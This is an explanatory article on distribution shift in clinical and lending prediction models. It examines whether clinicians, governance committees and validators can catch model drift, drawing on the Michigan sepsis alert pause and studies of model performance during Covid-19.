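# Human judgment as a safeguard when clinical and financial models meet distribution shift

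## What is distribution shift, and why might a person catch it?

Hospitals use statistical models to estimate, for example, the chance that a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and banks use them to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Developers build these models from the records of past patients or borrowers whose outcomes they already know, so the models work to the extent that new cases resemble the old ones. New cases often stop resembling the old ones, for example when a new disease arrives, a laboratory replaces a blood test, or a recession changes who falls behind on a loan. Distribution shift, also called dataset shift, is this kind of difference between the data developers used to train a model and the data it receives in use.

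A model usually keeps producing scores after a shift, and a score of 30% looks the same whether or not it is still right. Many hospitals, banks and regulators therefore count on professionals to notice the problem and step in. How easily anyone could notice it depends partly on what has changed.

### The kinds of shift

Let x stand for a model's inputs (age, blood pressure, income) and y for the outcome (sepsis or no sepsis, default or repayment). P(x) describes how common each combination of inputs is. P(y|x) is the probability of y given x, which a prediction model estimates. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) is an attempt to standardize the terms in a literature that used the same names for different things. It defines dataset shift as any situation in which the joint distribution P(x, y) differs between training and use,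 and then distinguishes several kinds.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh et al., 2021) gives the example of an urban hospital that acquires primary care practices in a rural area and so begins to admit a different mix of patients. Lenders face a version of this from the start. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records contain no outcomes for the applicants it rejected. A model trained on accepted borrowers but applied to all applicants must therefore score some kinds of people who were missing from its training data.

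In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, the overall frequency of the outcome, P(y), changes, while people with a given outcome look the same as before. The course notes *distribution shift* give the example of Covid-19 testing, where the share of positive tests rises and falls in waves even if the population and the way infection leads to a positive test hardly change. A lending equivalent would be a recession that doubles the share of borrowers who default, while defaulters as a group have the same incomes and debts on paper as before. P(y|x) also changes, but by Bayes' rule the odds of default are multiplied by the same factor for every applicant, so a statistician who knows the new default rate can rescale the scores.

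Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, so the same inputs no longer predict the same result. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* by Finlayson and colleagues gives the example of troponin, a protein that doctors measure to diagnose heart attacks. Older troponin tests came back positive almost exclusively after a heart attack, whereas newer high-sensitivity tests can be positive in a variety of conditions. A model that treats a positive result as it did before the switch will overestimate the chance of a heart attack. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a hypothetical bank whose data show that applicants in Oxford shoes repay and applicants in sneakers default. Once the bank lends on that basis, applicants catch on and all wear Oxfords without becoming more creditworthy, so their shoes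 no longer predict repayment.

The footwear example also changes P(x), since sneakers disappear, and real shifts are often mixed in this way. One reason, given in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, is that the overall frequency of an outcome depends on both P(x) and P(y|x), so a change in either will usually alter it too. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered simultaneous changes in P(x) and P(y|x) rarer than the pure kinds, and called them impossible to solve at the time. Their claim about rarity looks doubtful in medicine. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) followed a model of emergency admissions in Southampton into the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. Both the patients and the department's procedures were changing, and the researchers found it difficult to say which kind of shift had reduced the model's accuracy.

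The distinction still matters for detection. A computer can detect a covariate shift by comparing this month's inputs with last year's, without knowing how any case turned out, but it cannot detect a pure concept shift this way because the inputs stay the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which every cat is suddenly relabelled a dog and every dog a cat, while the pictures don't change. Someone has to wait for outcomes or know from another source that the world has changed.

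### Measuring the damage

Performance drift is a fall in a deployed model's measured accuracy over time, whatever its cause. The size of the fall depends on which accuracy measure is used. The table below uses invented figures for a sepsis model that scores 1,000 patients and sends an alert for everyone in the top group. In the last column, a concept shift has halved the true risk in every group, but the patients' recorded inputs have not changed.

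| Risk predicted by the model | Patients | Sepsis cases before the shift | Sepsis cases after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (alert) | 200 | 60 | 30 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 15 |
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 5 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct. It falls from 30% (60 of 200 alerts) before the shift to 15% afterwards. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. It is perfect at first, since 30% of the top group, 10% of the middle group and 2% of the bottom group have sepsis, as predicted. After the shift, every predicted probability is twice the observed frequency.

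AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the model ranks patients. It is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, counting ties as half; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In the table, it falls from 0.79 to 0.77. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would see almost no change, although each alert had become half as likely to be right. Counting alerts would not reveal the problem either, because the model still sends 200.

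Measures can even move in opposite directions. The AUROC of the Southampton model fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it, yet its average precision, which summarises PPV across possible alert thresholds, rose. Duckworth and colleagues attribute the rise to people with minor injuries staying away. A larger share of those who came therefore needed a bed, and a prediction of admission was more often correct for that reason alone. The model had not become better at telling patients who needed admission from those who didn't. At a threshold that caught three quarters of admissions, it raised more false alarms among people who went home.

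General language models fit this framework less neatly because their developers often do not disclose the training data. A hospital or bank then cannot compare P(x) in training with P(x) on its own wards or in its own loan files, so "shift" has to take a looser meaning. It can mean that the world has changed since the training data ended, for instance because a new treatment guideline has replaced an old one. It can also mean that current cases differ from those on which the hospital or bank tested the model, a comparison it can make. A vendor may also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and accuracy may then change even if the cases have not.

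### Broken legs

People might catch distribution shift mainly because they have access to facts that are not among a model's inputs. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave the classic example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) retells it. A sociologist has an equation that gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor fractured a femur a few days ago and is immobilised in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick with 84%. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are rare, but there are many different rare facts like this, and together they could affect a sizable number of cases.

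A distribution shift can be thought of as a "broken leg", a decisive fact that a person knows and the model lacks, that affects many cases at once. Laboratory staff know which day they switched to a new troponin test, and a loan officer may know that the town's largest employer has just closed. They can know this well before enough outcomes have accumulated for a statistician to measure the effect. This early knowledge is most valuable for concept shift, which may not be visible in the inputs alone.

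However, Meehl thought that people find far too many broken legs, and his argument with Grove is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a clinician sees a formula's yes-or-no predictions for 1,000 people and overrides 100 of them. The clinician and the formula agree on the other 900. If 60 of the overrides are right and 40 are wrong, the clinician makes 20 more correct predictions than the formula. Overriding therefore improves accuracy only if overrides are right more than half the time. Grove and Meehl collected 136 studies that compared human and mechanical prediction, in fields from medical diagnosis to parole and bankruptcy. The mechanical method was clearly better in 64 studies, about equal in 64, and clearly worse in 8. In most of the studies, the human judges had more information than the formula. Grove and Meehl conclude that broken-leg overrides tend to be wrong.

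That claim slightly overstates the evidence. In the 64 studies that ended roughly level, departures from the formula must have been right about as often as wrong, so on average they neither helped nor hurt. Grove and Meehl also point out that many disagreements arise because people weigh the same evidence less well and less consistently than the formula, not because they know special facts. The resulting errors could outweigh a smaller number of good overrides. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated these two kinds of disagreement, and they advised clinicians to override only in clear-cut cases. In Meehl's time, there was little direct evidence on how people did when they could see the formula's prediction. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes the book on one early study, in which college counsellors who knew the statistical prediction tended to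 do worse than the prediction itself, though the result was only of borderline significance.

The movie example works so well because anyone can verify a hip cast and everyone agrees on what it prevents. Under distribution shift, people can often verify that something has changed without knowing how much it affects the model's prediction. A doctor may know for certain that the laboratory has a new test and still have little idea how far to discount a score that depends on it.

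People can also defer to a model too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking it oneself. Finlayson and colleagues cite computer-aided reading of mammograms, where overreliance on the software made radiologists worse at detecting disease. Professionals with this habit would miss real broken-leg cases, and the same person might well override too much on one kind of case and too little on another.

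### Why average comparisons do not settle the matter

The 136 studies measure average accuracy, usually on cases similar to those used to build the formula, so they are not enough to establish whether people do better on shifted cases. For example, a model might be right on 90% of ordinary cases and 70% of shifted ones, and a doctor on 85% and 80%. If 2% of the test cases are shifted, the model averages 89.6% and the doctor 84.9%, which hides the doctor's advantage on the shifted cases.

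Grove and Meehl address something close to distribution shift when they answer clinicians who object that a published formula may not apply to their own clinic's patients. They reply that a formula with a 20% advantage over clinicians can lose, say, half of it in a new setting and still do better, unless there is a positive reason to think the new patients are extremely unlike the old ones. They add that the "subjective equation" in a practitioner's head, formed in other places under other supervisors, may transfer just as badly. The second point applies to distribution shift in general. Doctors too had trouble adapting to the new troponin tests, for example. The first point assumes that the loss is moderate, which is not always true. Finlayson and colleagues list a model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes whose AUROC was 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital.

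Even if a study showed that doctors beat a model on shifted cases, their advantage would help only if someone could tell, at the time, that a shift had occurred. Otherwise, doctors would have no more reason to override the model on shifted days than on ordinary ones, when overriding reduces accuracy.

### Three jobs, and the people who might do them

"Human oversight" of a model covers at least three jobs, which require different information. The first is noticing that the model has drifted, which is a pattern across many cases, like the fall in PPV from 30% to 15% in the table. The second is correcting a single output, which requires knowing that this patient does not have sepsis or that this borrower will repay. The third is deciding whether to pause or repair the model, which requires authority and a judgment about the alternative, since alerts that are right 15% of the time may still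 be better than no alerts.

A person who does one of these jobs well may still fail at the others. A nurse may correctly dismiss ten false alerts in a week but attribute each to the particular patient, never concluding that the model's performance has changed. A manager may see the drop in PPV in a monthly report but not know which of the 200 alerts were false.

The people who might catch a shift also differ in what they see and what they can do. Front-line users, such as doctors, nurses and loan officers, see individual cases and their circumstances, so they are the natural people to correct outputs. Finlayson and colleagues also ask them to flag models whose predictions stop matching their own judgment. A governance committee is a standing group that oversees the models in use, and in a hospital it has clinical and technical members. It can monitor accuracy and calibration across all patients,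 and it can switch a model off, as the University of Michigan's committee did with its sepsis alerts in April 2020. Independent validators, who are most established in banking, examine models that other people built. They test the assumptions and data, and can ask in advance what would happen if conditions changed. But they rarely see a patient or a borrower, and because they tend to work through periodic reviews, they may not be examining a model when a shift begins.

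## Why are clinicians expected to notice first?

Front-line staff may know about a change before statistics can show its effect. There is also a practical reason to rely on them. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2021 letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, says that the clinicians who use AI systems are generally responsible for identifying and reporting problems with them, and describes regulatory oversight at the time as inconsistent and undeveloped.

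Finlayson and colleagues say clinicians should flag models that stop matching their own judgment, and should often ask themselves whether their practice is unusual or has recently changed in a relevant way. Clinicians report either concern to the hospital's governance team, which has to make reporting easy and let them know that it has noted the concern and, where appropriate, acted on it. The team also monitors the model with statistical tools, so clinicians are not the only source of warning.

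A clinician's report that something has changed is easier to trust than a clinician's disagreement with a model, because Grove and Meehl's review suggests that the clinician may well be wrong when the two disagree. A nurse who reports that a new blood test is in use only has to be right about the test, and someone else can work out whether it matters.

### The checklist

Finlayson and colleagues sort the causes of distribution shift into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. For most causes, they list what front-line clinicians should look for and what the committee should do.

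The technology group includes an AI model that read X-rays for hip fractures. According to the supplement by Finlayson and colleagues, the model relied heavily on which scanner took the image, and its performance dropped significantly when researchers compared only images that matched on the scanner and similar details. Another model, which predicted deaths in intensive care, suddenly got worse when new data management software began recording the same measurements slightly differently. The committee should check which devices feed a model, review how a new record system's fields correspond to the model's inputs, and watch for statistical changes after the switch. Front-line staff should report changes in how they collect data, including new documentation templates that the IT department may miss, and flag models that seem to behave differently after an update.

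The supplement describes a system for diagnosing cataracts that was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study but less than 89% accurate in a trial across several Chinese hospitals. A model of cardiovascular risk became miscalibrated because more people were taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Committees should consider running a model silently at a new site, recording its outputs without showing them to clinicians, and should monitor its accuracy and calibration afterwards. Clinicians should report patients unlike those their service usually sees, such as visitors from another country, and flag models that begin to systematically overpredict or underpredict risk.

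The behaviour group covers changes in what patients do and in what staff do or write down. After the US Medicare agency introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and reported mortality among sepsis patients fell. A model trained on the old records would have learned a different meaning of "sepsis". The specificity of a melanoma detector (the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared) also varied by up to 40% depending on whether the skin had surgical marker on it. Committees should ask clinical and administrative groups about coming changes in coding, and front-line staff should flag subtle changes in practice.

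Front-line staff are well suited to some of these tasks because they use the new template or the marker pen. But they still need to know which changes matter. Researchers discovered the marker problem by testing the same moles with and without ink, and a nurse who had never heard of that experiment would have no reason to report using a pen. Staff have to report every change they see unless the committee tells them what each model is sensitive to.

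Spotting systematic overprediction is harder because each clinician sees only a few of the cases. Finlayson and colleagues ask whether clinicians are adequately prepared to recognise failing models, but they do not measure how well clinicians do it. Their main evidence that relying on clinicians can work is a single episode at the University of Michigan.

### The sepsis alerts at Michigan

The Epic Sepsis Model (ESM) is a risk score that the software company Epic builds into its hospital record system. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours, according to Karandeep Singh in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Singh co-wrote the letter and chaired Michigan's governance committee. Michigan sent an alert when an inpatient's score reached 6. In spring 2020, nurses there reported that alerts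 had risen to levels that, in Singh's words, "felt untenable". The committee paused the alerts in April, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first Covid-19 patient.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether alert counts supported what the nurses had reported. Singh was again a co-author. The hospitals belonged to four health systems: Michigan, NYU Langone in New York, Mass General Brigham in Boston and BJC HealthCare in St Louis. The researchers aligned each hospital's scores to the date of its first Covid-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first case, 953 of 10,159 patients triggered an alert on an average day, or 9%. Three weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 did, or 21%. Daily alerts had risen by 43% while the number of patients in the hospitals had fallen by 35%.

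The nurses were therefore right about the volume of alerts, and they seem to have spoken up quickly. Across the 24 hospitals, daily alerts stayed flat for two weeks after the first case and then climbed. If Michigan followed the average, the pause came only a week or two after the rise began. Accuracy statistics would probably have taken longer to reveal a problem.

It is unclear whether the alerts had become less accurate. Finlayson and colleagues call them "spurious", but Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy and acknowledge that sicker patients could explain the higher share. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many of the patients least likely to trigger an alert, but this accounts for only part of the higher share. If none of the 3,525 patients missing from the later census would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share from 9% to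 14% and left the number of alerts at 953 a day. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from patients with higher scores than the hospitals had been seeing, presumably in large part people with Covid-19.

Many of those 410 alerts could have been correct. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research in which more than a quarter of patients hospitalized with Covid-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. The share of correct alerts may even have risen, as the average precision of the Southampton admissions model did in the same months. Some false alerts may have been unrelated to the pandemic. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue* cites a June 2021 study that found the ESM less reliable at Michigan than Epic had claimed.

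The letter is also unclear about what kind of shift took place. It attributes the false alerts first to changes in patients' demographics, which alone would be covariate shift, and then to a changed relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is concept shift. The second explanation is plausible, since a fever in April 2020 was much more likely to mean Covid-19 than it had been in January. But the alert counts are consistent with both explanations, and also with a model that had lost no accuracy.

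Finlayson and colleagues present Michigan as a case in which clinicians saw that predictions no longer matched their judgment. Singh describes something closer to a complaint about workload. "Overalerting" can mean too many wrong alerts or too many alerts overall, and the published accounts do not report that nurses checked which alerts were wrong. Each nurse can notice a rise in volume during a shift, but a computer that counted alerts would also have detected it.

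The pause may still have been the right decision. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time. They also note that hospitals had designed their responses to these alerts around bacterial sepsis, so a correct alert might have led staff to take the wrong steps for a patient with Covid-19. A committee could reasonably switch the alerts off for those reasons without knowing whether the model had drifted, but it needed the authority to do so, which the nurses alone did not have.

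It would help to know what the other three health systems did, because their staff faced the same model in the same weeks. Wong and colleagues mention a pause only at Michigan, as do the university's announcement and the report in Fierce Healthcare, but this does not show that the others kept their alerts on. The researchers applied Michigan's threshold of 6 to every hospital, so their counts are not a record of what nurses in St Louis or Boston saw. Those counts generally rose at larger hospitals but varied at smaller ones. There is no published example of a second hospital in the group where clinicians complained and a committee acted.

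### How often clinicians report faults

The Michigan episode became known because people noticed the problem. To learn how often people notice, researchers have to start with the faults and check who reported them. Two studies did this with simpler tools, the rule-based reminders in hospital record systems (for example, "order a thyroid test if the patient has taken this drug for a year"). These rules break for some of the technology-related reasons listed in the letter, such as a software upgrade or a changed code, though they are not statistical models.

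*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) reviewed five years of alert counts for 226 rules at Oregon Health and Science University and confirmed four more faults.

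| Reminder | Hospital | Effect on the number of alerts | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | Boston | About 29% fewer than expected | By chance in a demonstration, after three years |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Boston | None for most of 850 days | Researchers' graphs |
| All reminders, after a software upgrade | Boston | More than 3 times the expected number | Many users reported it immediately |
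| Antiplatelet drugs for heart disease | Boston | Almost 4 times the expected number | Users reported it almost immediately |
| Order set for enoxaparin, a blood thinner | Oregon | From 60–100 a month to under 10 | Researchers' graphs |
| Flu vaccine before discharge | Oregon | Missing for two flu seasons | Researchers' graphs |
| Height measurement for cancer patients | Oregon | Fell to zero | Researchers' graphs |
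| Antiplatelet drugs for heart disease | Oregon | At least doubled, from about 200 a month | Researchers' graphs |

Users reported two of the eight faults, and both were large surges in alerts. After the Boston upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed suggestions for mammograms and Pap smears, which were obviously wrong. As far as the two studies show, users reported none of the five faults that reduced the number of alerts. They also didn't report the doubling in Oregon, perhaps because an extra 200 alerts a month meant very few for each doctor. Eight cases is a small sample, and the method is more likely to find faults that change the number of alerts, which a pure concept shift would not do.

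In a survey from the same paper by Wright and colleagues, 24 of 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software, had learned of faults from users, and only 6 from reviewing performance reports. This is limited evidence that clinicians notice faults first, because the question covered only faults that somebody found, and the sample was small and unrepresentative. None of the officers was totally confident that existing procedures would catch every fault before it reached users.

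Some faults that clinicians notice never reach anyone who could repair them. Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that users in Boston often knew about a malfunction while safety leaders and software developers mostly did not. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians about electronic medical records, found that physicians had formally reported 70.5% of incidents involving system reliability but only 29.7% of those involving usability. A model whose scores have become misleading does not crash, so it may well be closer to a usability problem. One physician had reported a problem to both the incident system and the support team and seen no response or improvement. Finlayson and colleagues hoped to prevent this experience by having committees answer every report. The people who investigate faults depend on these reports. In *Strategies used to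 detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, a study of an Australian health district, a member of the clinical informatics team said that "you don't have anything that can alert you" apart from clinicians.

Official databases contain little about AI. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues searched the US Food and Drug Administration's records of device problems from 2010 to 2023 and found 943 reports for 823 AI devices. More than 98% concerned fewer than five devices, chiefly a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor for consumers. Nearly three quarters of the reports did not record whether a health professional had made them, so researchers cannot use the database to work out how often clinicians report. It also has no category for distribution shift. Babic and colleagues give the example of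 a device that assigns an 80% chance of disease to each of 100 patients, of whom 30 turn out to have it. The device is badly miscalibrated, but no single prediction is clearly a malfunction, and the system accepts reports only about single events. They add that doctors who find a tool unhelpful may ignore it without filing a report.

The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) similarly found very few reports in the state's reporting system that named AI as a cause. In one, a new AI program for a monitoring device sent so many notifications that staff were overwhelmed and reportedly took longer to find an urgent result. The authority suspects that it is missing cases, partly because staff may not know that a device uses AI, and partly because a doctor who follows a bad recommendation may discover the error only much later.

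People can notice missing alarms if they have another source of information. The authority's newsletter also describes a nurse who realised that her pager was receiving no alarms for a patient with an irregular heartbeat. She tested the other nurses' pagers and found that none on her unit worked. The outage affected the whole hospital, and no other unit had noticed.

More data may come from ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit. Pennic (2026), in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*, reported in August 2026 that ECRI had extended its national reporting network to cover AI errors and near misses. Of the 124 people ECRI had also surveyed, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure.

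## What happened to clinical prediction models during the pandemic?

The alert counts at Michigan could not show whether the sepsis model had become less accurate. For other models, researchers have since compared predictions with patient outcomes before and during the pandemic. Most of these models still ranked patients nearly as well as before, but several produced a larger share of false alerts or gave probabilities that no longer matched how often patients died.

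### What the pandemic changed

The most visible change was in who came to hospital. Emergency department visits in the UK's National Health Service dropped by 57% in April 2020. In Southampton, Duckworth and colleagues had trained their admissions model on 40,309 visits and tested it on 37,367 from before the March 2020 lockdown and 4,726 from the weeks after it began. Because people with minor injuries stayed away, those who came were older and sicker on average. Postponed operations had a similar effect on surgical wards. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023) reports that emergencies at a university hospital in Munich rose from 18% of surgical cases before the pandemic to 23% in the first wave.

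Covid-19 also resembled diseases in the models' training data, such as bacterial infections. How much this mattered depended on what a model predicted. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) tracks a model in Amsterdam that predicts whether a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, will come back positive. The model's training data contained no Covid-19 patients, and 328 of the 3,035 emergency visits it scored between October 2021 and September 2022 involved the disease, but it still ranked patients about as well as it had in earlier tests.

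Changes in testing could be more damaging. *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022) evaluated a model that helps doctors decide which cancer patients to talk to early about their wishes for future care. During the pandemic, the model became substantially worse at identifying high-risk patients and stayed worse, although its calibration and overall ranking did not decline markedly. Fewer laboratory tests may have contributed. For example, a model might learn that patients without recent blood tests tend to be healthy, because doctors order fewer tests for healthy people. When clinics cut back on testing, some very ill patients also have no recent results, and the model gives them low risk scores. This is a concept shift, because a missing test now means something different.

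Some differences in model performance between 2019 and 2020 had causes other than the pandemic. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and Li, 2021) compared a model's live performance in 2020–21 with its performance on stored records from 2019–20. The model, which predicts infections caught in hospital, did slightly worse in live use, mainly because computer systems extracted and prepared the data differently, and less because of changes in patients and care.

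### How a lower outcome rate reduces PPV

Outcome rates also changed, which alone can make a model's alerts less reliable. The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses a model called Care Assessment Needs to estimate each veteran's chance of being hospitalised or dying within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) compared 27.8 million December scores from 2016 to 2020, covering 7.2 million veterans, with outcomes the following March. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, whom several VA programmes treat as high-risk, PPV fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. AUROC remained stable.

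The table below converts the published percentages into counts per 100,000 veterans. The middle column shows counts calculated as if only the outcome rate had changed. Rounding makes the PPVs differ slightly from the published ones.

| Per 100,000 veterans | December 2016 scores | Only the outcome rate changes | December 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went into hospital or died | 3,760 | 2,970 | 2,970 |
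| Correct flags | 1,820 | 1,438 | 1,420 |
| False flags | 8,170 | 8,237 | 8,570 |
| PPV | 18.2% | 14.9% | 14.2% |

In 2016, the model flagged 1,820 of the 3,760 veterans who went on to have the outcome (48.4%) and 8,170 of the 96,240 who did not (8.5%). The middle column applies the same percentages to a population in which only 2,970 have the outcome. The model would flag fewer people correctly and slightly more by mistake, so PPV falls to 14.9%. AUROC does not change, because it does not depend on how common the outcome is.

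The lower outcome rate therefore accounts for more than three points of the four-point fall in PPV. Most of the rest arises because the VA converts the scores into percentile ranks. The top tenth always includes the same share of veterans, so when fewer veterans are likely to be hospitalized, healthier ones are included.

Kolla and colleagues also blame changes in the inputs, though their results suggest these were not the main cause. Nineteen inputs had shifted noticeably, many of them measures of care such as office visits, telehealth and days in hospital. Retraining the model without the suspect inputs did not reduce the drift.

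It is unclear how much the pandemic contributed to the fall in PPV. PPV was still about 18% for the scores of December 2018 but under 16% for those of December 2019. The researchers measured outcomes for the December 2019 scores in March 2020, so Covid-19 could have affected only the last few weeks of the 90 days. This was the largest drop, but neither of their two shorter comparisons, 2016 with 2018 and 2019 with 2020, covers it. They mention better data and new diagnostic criteria as general reasons why outcome rates change, and such changes may have contributed here.

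The drift produced an estimated 18,288 additional false flags in a year, an increase of about 4%. It also affected a quality measure, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. A manager would have seen almost no change in this share, which was 2.9% in 2018 and 2.8% in 2020, but the proportion of those visits that went to false positives rose from 61% to 69%. The measure no longer covered the same group, though some of the veterans who were wrongly flagged may well have benefited from the visit.

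### The surgical models in Munich

Andonov and colleagues used 107,468 cases from June 2014 to March 2020 to build models that predict death after surgery from information available beforehand. They then tested the models on later patients. Their more stable model, which combines many small decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.951 before the pandemic and 0.914 in April and May 2020. Its average precision fell by almost half, from 0.144 to 0.074. Both measures recovered without any changes to the model, and by the second wave AUROC was 0.944 and average precision was 0.177.

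Only 22 of the 2,251 patients in the first wave died, so the fall may be less dramatic than it looks. Average precision depends heavily on how many of the highest-scoring patients die, and when deaths are this rare, a few patients can change it a lot. The confidence intervals for the two AUROCs also overlap. At the researchers' alert threshold, the model flagged 17 of the 22 patients who died, a slightly higher share than before, while its false alarm rate among survivors rose from 7.3% to 10.6%. These figures imply that PPV fell only from about 7.6% to 6.7%.

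A second study, *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* (Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues, 2024), at first appears to confirm the result. The researchers used software to build 269 models automatically. On average, AUROC fell from 0.92 in January to March 2020 to 0.87 in April and May, and average precision from 0.22 to 0.07. The death rate was about 1% in both periods, so a lower outcome rate cannot explain the loss here, although it largely explains the loss at the VA.

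However, the two teams overlap, and the second study also tested its models on 2,251 patients and 22 deaths from the same two months, apparently the same people. Testing 269 models on 22 deaths shows that many models performed poorly on these patients, but it is weak evidence of how they would have performed on others. The starting point was also unusually good, since the models' average precision was only 0.12 on the 2014–2019 records that the researchers had set aside for validation.

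Kagerbauer and colleagues tried to make the models more robust in advance. They gave recent data more weight, trained only on the last six months before the pandemic, and rescaled the numerical inputs, but none of this prevented the decline.

Retraining afterwards did not clearly help either. Andonov and colleagues added the first-wave patients to the training data and tested the new models on surgery between June and September 2020. The retrained decision-tree model had an average precision of 0.052, against 0.150 for the original. They conclude that hospitals should not retrain too early, because the change may be temporary. The advice is sensible, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. First-wave patients made up only about 2% of the new training data, and the retrained models already did worse on their own validation data, so part of the difference may be due to chance in how the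 models were built.

### Models that mainly lost calibration

Some models ranked patients well but gave the wrong probabilities. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, studied 34,912 Covid-19 patients at Northwell Health, a hospital system in New York. The 28-day survival rate rose from 77% among the patients used to build and first test their survival calculator to 89% among the 25,677 later patients. The average gap between predicted and observed survival grew from about 5 percentage points to about 12, presumably because the calculator's predictions still reflected the higher death rate of the first months.

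Multiplying every patient's predicted odds of survival by the same factor, and updating that factor as new results came in, reduced the gap to about 2 points. This kind of rescaling suits a label shift. Each update keeps the patients in the same order and needs far less data than rebuilding the model, which may be why the correction worked when retraining in Munich did not.

Calibration can also deteriorate when the death rate stays the same. *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality* compared predictions with deaths among 1,618 patients in Barcelona over three waves. About 20% died within 45 days in each wave, but the average predicted risk rose from 18.1% to 23.5%, so the model went from underestimating deaths to overestimating them. Later patients had characteristics associated with higher mortality in the first wave. A hospital that monitored only its death rate would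 have missed the problem.

### Models that held up

Other models' performance declined little. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested six models of sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals. The team included staff of Dedalus, the software company whose models it tested. AUROC did not change significantly between years for any model, though some of the sepsis and delirium models lost calibration.

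The team reports no surge in alerts during the pandemic. But at one hospital, the share of cases with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although sepsis did not become more common. The increase began before Covid-19, and the researchers think it is probably linked to the growing number of observations in each patient's record. Staff there would have received almost 50% more alerts over three years, without a sudden jump like the one Michigan's nurses noticed.

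*Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* describes a lung cancer model that stayed calibrated on later patients without correction. The model used only information available at diagnosis, which may have protected it from later disruption to tests and appointments. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* reports a small drop in performance for a model that predicts kidney injury in intensive care. Its AUROC was 0.88 in development, 0.84 on patients from the pandemic and 0.82 at seven other hospitals, so performance fell slightly more at new hospitals than during the pandemic.

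### Was it a collapse, and who noticed?

"Collapse" would suggest that models became almost useless, and their ability to rank patients did not fall nearly that far.

| What the model predicts | Earlier AUROC | AUROC in the pandemic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency admission, Southampton | 0.856 | 0.826 | Duckworth and colleagues |
| Death after surgery, Munich | 0.951 | 0.914 | Andonov and colleagues |
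| Covid-19 survival, Northwell | 0.772 | 0.758 | Levy and colleagues |
| Covid-19 death, Barcelona | 0.837 (first wave) | 0.789 (third wave) | *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality* |
| Sepsis, German community hospital | 0.964 (2019) | 0.955 (2020) | Cabanillas Silva and colleagues |
| Positive blood culture, Amsterdam | 0.75–0.81 | 0.78 | Schinkel and colleagues |

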